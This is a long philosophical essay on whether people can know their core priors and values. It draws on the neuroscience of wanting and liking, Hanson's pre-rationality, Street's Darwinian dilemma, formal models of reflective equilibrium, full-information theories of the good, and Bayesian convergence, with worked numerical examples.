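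Many people would say that pleasure is what they really value for its own sake. Until the late 1980s, Berridge and most of his colleagues assumed that wanting a reward and liking it were parts of one process, and that dopamine produced both. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the evidence that changed their minds. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in certain reward areas of rats' brains. The rats never again ate or drank voluntarily, but they still made the normal facial expressions of liking when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them eat more without increasing their liking for the food. Liking seems to depend on a few small areas, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, where opioids and some other chemicals can increase it but dopamine cannot.

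A rat's facial expressions are uncertain evidence of what it feels, so Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when he means the underlying processes. But later studies of people also separate wanting from liking. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward, but not how much they like it. Patients with untreated Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, and they acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still link low dopamine to reduced pleasure. Even so, the human ratings make it hard to maintain that people want things only in proportion to the pleasure they get from them.

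Wanting can even occur without any feeling or aim the person can report. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer who inferred values from choices would conclude that they held a value they sincerely denied having.

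Berridge separates this kind of "wanting" from a third process, cognitive desire, which rests on memory and expectations about what an action will bring. The two usually go together, but in addiction someone can crave a drug that she no longer expects to enjoy and sincerely wants to give up. The gambler's wish to save for his daughter is a cognitive desire, and it seems closest to what people mean by valuing something for its own sake. But people can be wrong about their reasons, and he might be reporting what he thinks a father should want.

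Another case in Berridge's review suggests that we shouldn't dismiss the gambling just because a drug caused it. When doctors first switched on an electrode in a man's brain, he remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its famous cathedral. He went the day after the operation. The electrode probably caused his wish, but few people would say that the wish wasn't his. The gambler's craving looks alien mainly because he rejects it and it is ruining him. So the neuroscientist who watched the woman buy her croissant could now hope to distinguish wanting from liking, but would still have to decide which of them, if either, reveals what she values.

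### Expectations that paid off

Selection could also build in expectations. Spurrett repeats an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, in which hairs on a cockroach's head detect a gust of air and make it run. The response is useful because enough of these gusts come from predators. Suppose that one gust in 50 does, that running reduces the cockroach's fitness by 1 unit, and that staying put when a predator is there reduces it by 1,000. Staying put then reduces fitness by 20 units on average, so the cockroach should always run, although 49 alarms in 50 are false. It would also run every time if it wrongly put the chance of a predator at nearly 1 instead of 0.02. As with bets, behaviour alone doesn't show which of the two credences it has, so selection can't favour the accurate one unless they lead to different behaviour somewhere.

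A response can also stop working when the world changes. Tooby and Cosmides write that an evolved mind "meets the present only as a version of the past". For example, flying towards light may have served moths well enough until people invented candles.

Development adds to what selection supplies. In 1970, Wayne Hershberger reported that chickens raised in cages lit from below still interpreted shading as if the light came from above, so their experience can't have taught them to. People seem more flexible, since a little training shifted the same assumption in adults. Speech perception is more flexible still. Janet Werker and Richard Tees found in 1984 that babies from English-speaking homes could distinguish certain foreign speech sounds at six to eight months, but most could no longer do so by their first birthday. An adult's sense of which sounds are different therefore depends on what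 she heard as a baby, even though it feels like something she has always had. Selection may have built in a way of learning speech sounds and left the details to experience.

An expectation like the chickens' fits the definition of a core prior fairly well, since it doesn't come from the individual's own evidence or reasoning. Its evolved origin gives some reason to trust it where false beliefs would have harmed the individual's ancestors. For example, human ancestors who misjudged the distance to a branch could fall out of the tree. But being wrong about the size of the universe didn't harm them, so people can't defend strong hunches about that in the same way.

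### Learning how one came by a prior

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) turns this kind of doubt into a formal condition. He imagines a gene for optimism. A woman had an equal chance of inheriting this gene from her mother or a gene for pessimism from her father, and her sister independently had the same chances. The woman inherited the optimism gene and her sister inherited the pessimism gene. Suppose optimists start with a credence of 0.7 that next winter will be mild, and pessimists with 0.5. Can the woman keep her credence of 0.7 after learning all this?

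In the usual Bayesian models, she can't even ask the question, because everyone knows everyone's prior from the start. Hanson therefore adds a "pre-prior", written q, which represents what she would think about the world and about the origin of her prior before finding out which prior she had received. He calls her pre-rational if learning this would lead her to exactly the prior she has:

q(E, given that she received prior p) = p(E)

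The condition has to hold for every prior she might have received. In the example, the chance of a mild winter would have to be 0.7 if she inherited optimism and 0.5 if she inherited pessimism. But genes pass from parent to child without regard to the weather, so the two chances must be equal. If her prior depends on which gene she got, she can't both satisfy the condition and accept the ordinary theory of inheritance.

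Hanson proves a more general result and illustrates it with two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. If they are pre-rational, neither can think that the chance of nature having switched their priors was the same whether the universe is finite or infinite. Each has to believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior contains no further information. Nothing known about genes or upbringing supports such a belief. Hanson concludes that people who agree about where their priors came from should have the same prior. He allows that an attitude typical of the whole species might be consistent with pre-rationality, since it wouldn't justify differences between people.

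### The robot and the coin

*Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, an essay by Wei Dai, applies the pre-rationality condition to a robot that will see one toss of coin A. Its programmer chose its prior by tossing a different coin, B. If B landed heads, the robot gives A a 0.6 chance of heads, and if B landed tails, a 0.4 chance. The robot knows this. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that A's chance of heads is 0.6 when B lands heads and 0.4 when B lands tails. But the programmer insists that the coins are independent, and no pre-prior that accepts this can satisfy the condition.

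The robot hasn't broken any of the usual Bayesian rules. A commenter on the essay suggests that it should keep its pre-prior and change its prior to whatever the condition requires. Dai replies that this would change nothing. An optimistic robot thinks that A has a 0.6 chance of heads however B landed, so conditioning on having received the optimistic prior still gives 0.6. It violates the condition only in the case that didn't happen. A pre-prior of 0.5 would correct it, but the robot doesn't have one.

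Dai's tentative solution is for the robot to consider the version of itself that would have existed if B had landed the other way. The two are so alike that if one moves to 0.5, the other will too, and 0.5 is the only number symmetrical between their priors. If we penalize error by the square of the gap between a forecast and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails), then under the optimistic robot's prior of 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.28 for 0.4. The average penalty for the two versions is therefore 0.26 if both keep their priors and 0.25 if both move. The optimist prefers the joint move only if it gives weight to a version of itself that it knows doesn't exist. If it cares only about its actual forecast, it should stay at 0.6. The woman faced the same choice when the predictor asked her for $100 after the coin had landed.

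Abram Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, even though it violates no law of probability. Demski also thinks Dai has found a serious gap, because the condition describes a reasoner who has already dealt with her origins and includes no method for others to do the same. Hanson says that a reasoner should take into account background information, about genetics for example, but he doesn't say what her prior must be like for this information to lead her to meet the condition. Demski has a rough model of how she could repair her prior. If cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's memory, its designer can have it correct a belief whenever it finds evidence that a ray has changed that belief. This works only as long as the damage spares the parts that do the correcting, and someone who doubts her whole prior can't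 assume that any part of it is undamaged.

Demski also worries that if no real agent has a pre-prior, it isn't clear why a condition stated in terms of one should persuade anybody. A reply in the discussion, evidently Hanson's, compares the condition to other rules of rationality, which also set a goal without giving a procedure for reaching it. That seems fair, but the condition gives the robot less guidance than probabilism gives someone whose credences add up to 1.2, who at least learns that the total must come down to 1.

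The condition may also be too strict. In the discussion of Dai's essay, a commenter imagines a lottery for kits that build an AI. A sensible woman wins, and her AI believes that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If a superstitious woman had won, her AI would have believed that her next ticket had a 1 in 10 chance. The first AI sees no reason to compromise with the second, but by Hanson's definition it isn't pre-rational. Hanson accepts this and explains that he was mainly concerned with disagreements among people who all regard one another as sane. The condition has force in those cases, because a woman who knows that she differs from her sister only by chance needs a reason to prefer her own starting point. It isn't enough that her starting point seems right to her, since her sister can say the same about her own.

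### Street's argument about evaluative starting points

The philosopher Sharon Street made a similar challenge to confidence in values in her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Her target is realism, the view that some things are good, or give people reasons to act, regardless of anyone's attitudes. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
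2. According to realism, the truth about what is valuable doesn't depend on what people value.
3. Either selection pushed people's values towards that truth or it had no such connection with it.
4. If there was no connection, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values were mostly correct.
5. If there was a connection, the realist has to explain it by claiming that ancestors who recognized truths about value left more descendants, and a simpler explanation is available.
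6. The realist must therefore accept either scepticism about value or a poor scientific theory, and it is better to give up realism.

The first premise has a good deal of support. People nearly everywhere think that the survival of their children counts in favour of an act, and an ancestor who felt the opposite would have left few descendants. Charles Darwin speculated that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street needs to claim only that selection shaped the basic inclinations people started from, not that it produced detailed moral opinions.

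The simpler explanation in the fifth premise is that caring for children led ancestors to feed and protect them. This explains the attitude whether or not children's lives have value independently of it. A mother would be just as likely to find it obvious that her child matters if the realist's claim were false, so its seeming obvious is no evidence for the claim. Selection for accurate perception is different, because any explanation of why seeing a branch helped an ancestor has to mention the branch.

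The main realist reply is to accept that selection shaped our ancestors' attitudes and look for something that explains both the attitudes and their truth. David Enoch, for example, proposes that survival, or something close to it, is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured attitudes that promoted survival, so it favoured attitudes that were roughly correct, even though no ancestor detected any truth about value. The match between the attitudes and the truth then isn't a coincidence, and explaining it doesn't require the theory that Street criticizes.

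Street objects that Enoch, in assuming that survival is good, assumes the kind of claim in dispute. A creature that evolved to value something worthless could defend its values in the same way, by assuming that the worthless thing was good. Realists answer that everyone has to start somewhere, and that nobody can defend the reliability of the senses without relying on them. This comparison helps Enoch only up to a point, because people can use their senses to find errors in them. They have discovered illusions and blind spots this way, and could have found that the senses were generally unreliable, but largely didn't. Assuming that survival is good is much less likely to expose an error in the attitudes that selection produced. Realists can show that their view is consistent, but they haven't given an independent reason to trust their starting points.

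This concerns only whether the mother is responding to a value that would exist even if she didn't value her child. It doesn't cast doubt on whether she values the child for the child's own sake.

### Averaging beliefs and averaging values

If the sisters who disagree about the winter move to the average of their credences, 0.6, they can expect to do better as a pair. If the winter is mild, their forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.25, an average of 0.17, while the shared forecast has a squared error of 0.16. If the winter is harsh, the average is 0.37 and the shared forecast's error is 0.36. One sister's forecast gets worse, but neither can tell in advance whose. Averaging only removes some of the error due to chance. It doesn't add any knowledge, as a commenter on Demski's essay points out, and if both starting points are worthless, the average will be fairly worthless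 too.

Suppose a random gene made one sister love music and the other love the sea. In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply, so that everyone ends up with the same utility function. He thinks this would reduce Hanson's condition to absurdity unless someone can explain why it covers only beliefs. Hanson replies that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't vary when the world doesn't, whereas values are about the person who has them. The sisters' forecasts can be wrong about the weather, but the sister who loves music isn't misjudging how much the sea matters. If the two have to share a holiday, they may compromise without either of them correcting a mistake.

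Hanson's reply works better for music than for morality. If realism is true, moral convictions are also about something beyond the person who holds them, and sisters who disagree about cruelty to animals because of a random gene would have the same reason to average their views as sisters who disagree about the weather. If Street is right, the sisters who disagree about cruelty have no such reason, though one of them might still change her mind because of other things she values. Demski thinks it is reasonable to average beliefs but not values, but calls it awkward that the distinction is "somewhat fuzzy".

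That fuzziness can affect what someone should do. Suppose two sisters are each considering a house by a river, and living elsewhere would leave either of them 1.7 units worse off, ignoring the flood risk. The calmer sister puts the chance of a flood at 0.02 and the harm at 50, so her expected harm is 1 and she buys. The other sister has a gene for anxiety that raises her expected harm to 2, so she refuses. If the gene raised her credence to 0.04 and left the harm at 50, averaging beliefs with her sister would lower her credence to 0.03 and her expected harm to 1.5, and she should buy. If the gene instead made a flood twice as bad for her and left her credence at 0.02, averaging would change nothing, and she should not buy. Her refusal fits both accounts, and introspection may tell her only that the river frightens her.

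## Whether reflection finds core priors and values or makes them

The sister who fears the river can compare her fear with how she treats other risks, read about floods, and ask which of her reactions she still agrees with afterwards. She might end up with opinions that she never held before and would not have reached if she had thought about things in a different order, although people often describe this process as finding out what she really believes and values.

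### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

The best-known philosophical account of this kind of thinking is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 for rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she changes whichever she is less willing to keep, then checks the result against her other judgements, stopping when everything fits. She also has to decide which judgements to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive view that allows any opinion as a starting point, whereas Rawls wanted only judgements that people make calmly and confidently.

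Suppose a woman believes that people should always keep their promises. On her way to a lunch she has promised to attend, she finds an injured cyclist and judges that she should miss the lunch to drive him to hospital. She is surer of this than of her principle, so she amends the principle to say that people should keep their promises unless breaking one would prevent serious harm. But she also promised her dying father that she would spend his savings on restoring his boat, and she has always thought she must keep that promise. A charity could use the money to prevent serious harm, so under her new principle she should break it.

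She could change her mind about the boat, or she could amend the principle again so that only emergencies she meets in person release her from a promise. Either change would bring her to an equilibrium.

If she was always much surer of her duty to her father than of any general claim about harm, her starting views determined the outcome before she reflected, though she didn't yet hold the principle about emergencies. If she was equally sure of both, her starting views left the outcome open, and a news report about a famine that morning might have tipped her towards the charity.

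### Running the procedure on a computer

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this procedure into a computer model. The modelled person has commitments, which are sentences she accepts or rejects, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The logical relations between the sentences are fixed. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory:

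score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles have more implications. Faithfulness falls when she drops or denies commitments she started with. The weights on these three measures, a, s and f, add up to 1. The program picks the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. It breaks ties at random.

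In one example, a reasoner starts by accepting five judgements. Principle A implies judgements 1, 2 and 3 but contradicts 4. Principle B implies 3, 4 and 5 but contradicts 2. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, two end points are equally good.

| | At the start | One end point | The other end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | No stated view | Accepts | Rejects |
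| Principle B | No stated view | Rejects | Accepts |
| Judgement 1 | Accepts | Accepts | No view |
| Judgement 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Judgement 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Judgement 4 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Judgement 5 | Accepts | No view | Accepts |

Which one she reaches depends on chance. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the program first adopts principle B and keeps judgement 1 as a second principle. It then rejects judgement 2, which conflicts with B. It drops judgement 1 from the theory because a simpler theory scores better, and then from her commitments because nothing in the theory supports it any more. It would be odd to say she believed in principle B all along, since judgement 2 ruled it out.

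A small change at the start can break the tie. If she begins by rejecting judgement 4 instead of accepting it, she ends with principle A. If she begins by accepting judgements 1, 2 and 3 and only one principle, B, she gives up B and again ends with A.

The outcome also depends on the weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix them, let them vary with the topic, or let each person choose her own. A high weight on faithfulness makes the procedure conservative. If nothing in a person's mind corresponds to definite weights, her starting views alone may not determine where she ends up, even when there are no ties.

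Later simulations with the same model measured how often reflection leads to a single answer. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations among seven sentences, with two random starting points for each set. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium, a highest-scoring state in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. Of the starting points that did, 77% led to only one full equilibrium. But when both starting points for the same set each led to only one, the two equilibria were the same only 27% of the time.

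Reflection still brought people closer together. Of the paired starting points, 7% were logically compatible, compared with 31% of the end points. For 30 sets of relations, the simulations covered all 2,186 possible starting points. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but only 22 of these equilibria were distinct. Yet in every set, each of the seven sentences was accepted at some end point and rejected at another.

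These figures suggest that reflection rules out most combinations of views without settling any particular question for everyone. They probably overstate how often a real person's starting views determine where she ends up, because she considers far more than seven sentences and has no exact weights. The figures may also depend on details of the model, which Freivogel and Cacean (2024) examine numerically in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) use a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Every individual in it reaches an equilibrium, but they found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

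### What she would want with full information

Nobody in these models learns anything new about the world, but many mistakes about values come from ignorance. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, doesn't really want the bleach. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with what she would want herself to want if she knew everything about herself and her situation and made no errors of reasoning. The second "want" matters because a fully informed person would have no wish to look up when a film starts, but she would still want her uninformed self to look it up.

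Michael Smith gave a related account of reasons in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which includes having the relevant true beliefs and making her desires more coherent and unified. He also held that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances.

According to *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), part of these theories' appeal is that they make a person's good depend on something in her, so it isn't puzzling why she should care about it. They also allow her to be wrong about her values. But they require that there be a fact about what she would want if fully informed.

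In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised several objections, which crazy88 and a co-author review in a LessWrong essay about an AI proposal. Sobel argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias. For example, a woman who has lived in ten cities can't find out what it is like to know only one village and be content there. Perhaps she could live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering the village after all those cities may be very unlike having lived there, and that the process might drive her mad.

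Sobel also points out that a person's informed opinions would change over time, so she would have many advisers, her informed selves at different times, who disagree. An adviser used to near-perfection might see her ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

The essay responds to the disagreement by proposing a parliament, in which versions of her that have developed from different times and along different paths vote and trade with one another. No version has to live every life, so none has to forget anything. The essay defends the parliament only as a way of learning roughly what she values, and concedes that it may fail as a definition of her values. Someone also has to choose the members, and if most of her possible lives would drive her mad, a random selection would give the mad versions a majority. The parliament seems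 a sensible way to get advice, but if two fair voting rules would give different results, whoever picks the rule helps to decide what she values.

Connie Rosati doubts that such advisers have any authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her work, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* addresses Rosati's complaint that full-information accounts identify a person with their present motives, although the person may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu answers that the person's ideals are among those motives. This answer works for the gambler who already wants to stop gambling, but it is less help to someone who is still deciding what kind of person to be and has no ideal yet.

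### More than one way to idealize

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith asks which improved version of a person determines her values. If someone could read a utility function in her mind, they could easily give her more information and check that her values stayed the same. Carlsmith thinks human minds are too jumbled for that. On the view he examines, her values are whatever the improvement produces, so nobody can use them to check whether the improvement went wrong.

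He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her real values are selfish if full information includes the novel, but not if reading it counts as brainwashing. After reading it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but she would say the same if it had brainwashed her. The order in which she reads things might also matter, even if she eventually reads everything.

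She could choose the procedure she now trusts most. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about values, and she could not find out if her choice was a mistake. If she instead chooses the procedure that her improved self would approve of, she has to specify which improved self. Almost any procedure can pass this test, since even a person it turned into an egoist would then approve of it. She might ask for ten copies of herself to think for a thousand years, but then a hundred copies could check their work, and there is no obvious place to stop.

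One reply is that the procedures may converge, in which case the choice between them doesn't matter. Carlsmith allows that they might, but nobody has shown that they do. Another reply is to tolerate some vagueness. None of the altruist's plausible improved selves would want to spend her life eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for her even if they disagree about much else. A commenter on the essay suggests improving in small steps, so that each self only has to trust the next one. The commenter finds this useful for fixing obvious problems, but expects it to help less once those are fixed.

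Carlsmith concludes that a person has to create some of her values by choosing, and that no hypothetical version of herself can bind her, even if every procedure for reflection leads to the same version. I find this persuasive where the procedures disagree, but where they agree, it depends on the case. Suppose she reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. If she would refuse it after any procedure that told her what was in the glass, then she is mistaken about how to get water, and she doesn't have to create a value to see that.

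### Preferring another prior or utility function

A person who reflects may also conclude that she would rather have different starting points. This can look incoherent, because a rational agent seems bound to think her own prior is the best. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 that a certain large number is prime. If we penalize credences by their squared error, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for her own credence and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. She expects a penalty above 0.21 for any other figure that someone names.

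Abram Demski rejects this conclusion in *Reflective Bayesianism*. She can believe that another set of credences is better than hers without knowing what they are. A reliable factoring program will give the number a credence of 1 or 0, whichever is correct, so she expects it to have a penalty of 0. She can therefore prefer the program's credence to her own, and so prefer to change her mind by calculation alone. (Hanson's pre-rationality condition starts instead from the way she came by her prior.)

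Demski makes the same claim about utility functions. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and expects that he would kill some if he took it. Demski agrees that agents tend to protect their values from arbitrary changes, but denies that they must resist every change. Suppose a man who is bored by music thinks he would be a happier and kinder husband if he loved it as his wife does. His utility function ranks futures in which he has various utility functions, and the future in which he keeps his present one need not rank first.

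But in both examples, the agent judges the alternative using credences and values she already has. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) that this is unavoidable. Someone who asks whether to trust simple theories, or to expect the future to resemble the past, has to use her current way of reasoning to answer. Setting all her assumptions aside wouldn't make her neutral, because a mind without assumptions can't draw any conclusions. He imagines creatures who think that whatever has happened most often is least likely to happen again, and who defend this rule on the grounds that it has never worked before.

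These creatures approve of their own prior, so such approval proves little. But a reasoner can also find fault with her own thinking. In one of Demski's examples, a reasoner sees an endless series of alternating zeros and ones, and keeps giving each new digit a 1/3 chance of being a one. She may never notice the pattern, but she can notice that half the digits have been ones and raise her credence to 1/2. She has used one part of her thinking, a habit of checking her record, to correct another. Reflection therefore seems better at exposing bad starting points than at proving that the surviving ones are correct or were there from the beginning.

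### What it costs not to know one's prior

Suppose a woman can't tell whether her prior that her well is contaminated was 0.2 or 0.5. A test comes back positive, a result 100 times as likely if the well is contaminated as if it is clean. Her new odds are her prior odds multiplied by 100.

| Prior | Odds before the test | Odds after the test | Credence after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 100 to 99 | 0.50 |
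| 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 25 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

Suppose buying a filter lowers her utility by 1 unit, and drinking contaminated water would lower it by 4. Before the test, she should buy the filter if her prior is 0.5, since the expected harm is then 2, but not if it is 0.2, since the expected harm is then 0.8. If she assumes 0.5 when 0.2 is right, she loses 0.2 units of expected utility, and the reverse mistake loses her 1. After the test, the expected harm is above 3.8 for both priors, so she should buy the filter either way and loses nothing by not knowing her prior.

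The difference between the priors can still matter if the stakes are lopsided. Suppose permanently sealing the well would gain her 1 unit if it is contaminated and lose her 30 if it is clean. Sealing it then has an expected value of −0.19 with the lower prior and 0.69 with the higher one. The two credences look close only because both are near 1; the odds of contamination are still four times as high with the higher prior, and would be after any number of tests.

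In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who conditionalize on the same observations can each be certain that their forecasts of future observations will converge in the long run. The result requires that neither person give zero probability to any set of possible histories to which the other gives a positive probability. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence will take. For example, a person with a prior of one in a million would still have a credence of only about one in ten thousand after a positive test that raised the odds a hundredfold.

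Convergence can also fail altogether:

- A neighbour who is certain that the well is clean will stay certain whatever the tests find.
- Another neighbour thinks the laboratory sells filters and reports contamination whatever it finds. He learns nothing from its tests, so further positive results make the woman surer and leave him where he was.
- Two hypotheses may predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can then change their relative odds, and any difference between two people's priors about them will last.
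- The truth may be missing from the list of hypotheses.

Demski illustrates the last problem with a fair coin. A reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and she is 99.9% confident in a false hypothesis. After 45 heads and 55 tails, she would be just as confident in the other. If the tosses continue forever, she will keep switching between the two.

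### Whether values converge too

A positive test can lead two people to buy a filter if both want to avoid illness, but it isn't evidence of how bad illness is compared with spending the money. Bayes' theorem has no counterpart that updates terminal values on evidence and makes them converge. If realists are right, there may be evidence about what is good, and beliefs about it could converge. But that would change what people want for its own sake only if their desires followed their beliefs.

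Reflection might make values converge in some other way, as Smith expected. This happened a little in the simulations, where compatible views became more common. People who share experiences may also come to want similar things, but bidders in the noise auctions converged only with others in their own market.

People with different values can still come to agree on what to do. If one thinks drinking contaminated water would be 4 times as bad as paying for the filter and another thinks it would be 40 times as bad, both should buy the filter after the test. Their agreement doesn't show that their values have moved closer, and it could disappear if the price went up.

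### Deciding under a range of priors and values

This suggests that someone who can't identify her starting points can list the priors and values she finds credible and work out which choice is best under each, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Before the test, with priors from 0.2 to 0.5 and harms from 4 to 40, the expected harm of drinking the water ranges from 0.8 to 20, which doesn't settle whether to spend 1 on a filter. After the test, it ranges from about 3.8 to 39.6, so she can buy the filter without deciding which prior or value is really hers.

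She still has to choose the range. If she had allowed any prior from 0.01 to 0.99, her credences after the test would run from 0.50 to 0.9999. If she had allowed everything from 0 to 1, they would still run from 0 to 1, and she would have learned nothing. With a very narrow range, she would get an answer only by ignoring possibilities that she can't rule out. Her present judgement is all she has to go on in choosing, as it was for Alice when she revised her prior for crazy predictors.

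The woman deciding between a teaching post and a research post gave helping others a weight somewhere from 0.55 to 0.8. Neither post is better throughout that range, so she needs a further rule, such as choosing the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. The research post falls short of the teaching post by at most 0.6, when the weight is 0.8. The teaching post can fall short of the research post by 1.15, when the weight is 0.55, so the rule favours research. But the rule reflects a particular attitude to being wrong, which she may not have had before she looked for a rule.

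She could also make a choice she can undo, such as taking a one-year research contract. This helps if she expects to learn more about the two jobs. It is less useful for finding out how much she cared about achievement when she signed, because a year of research may change how much she cares about it.
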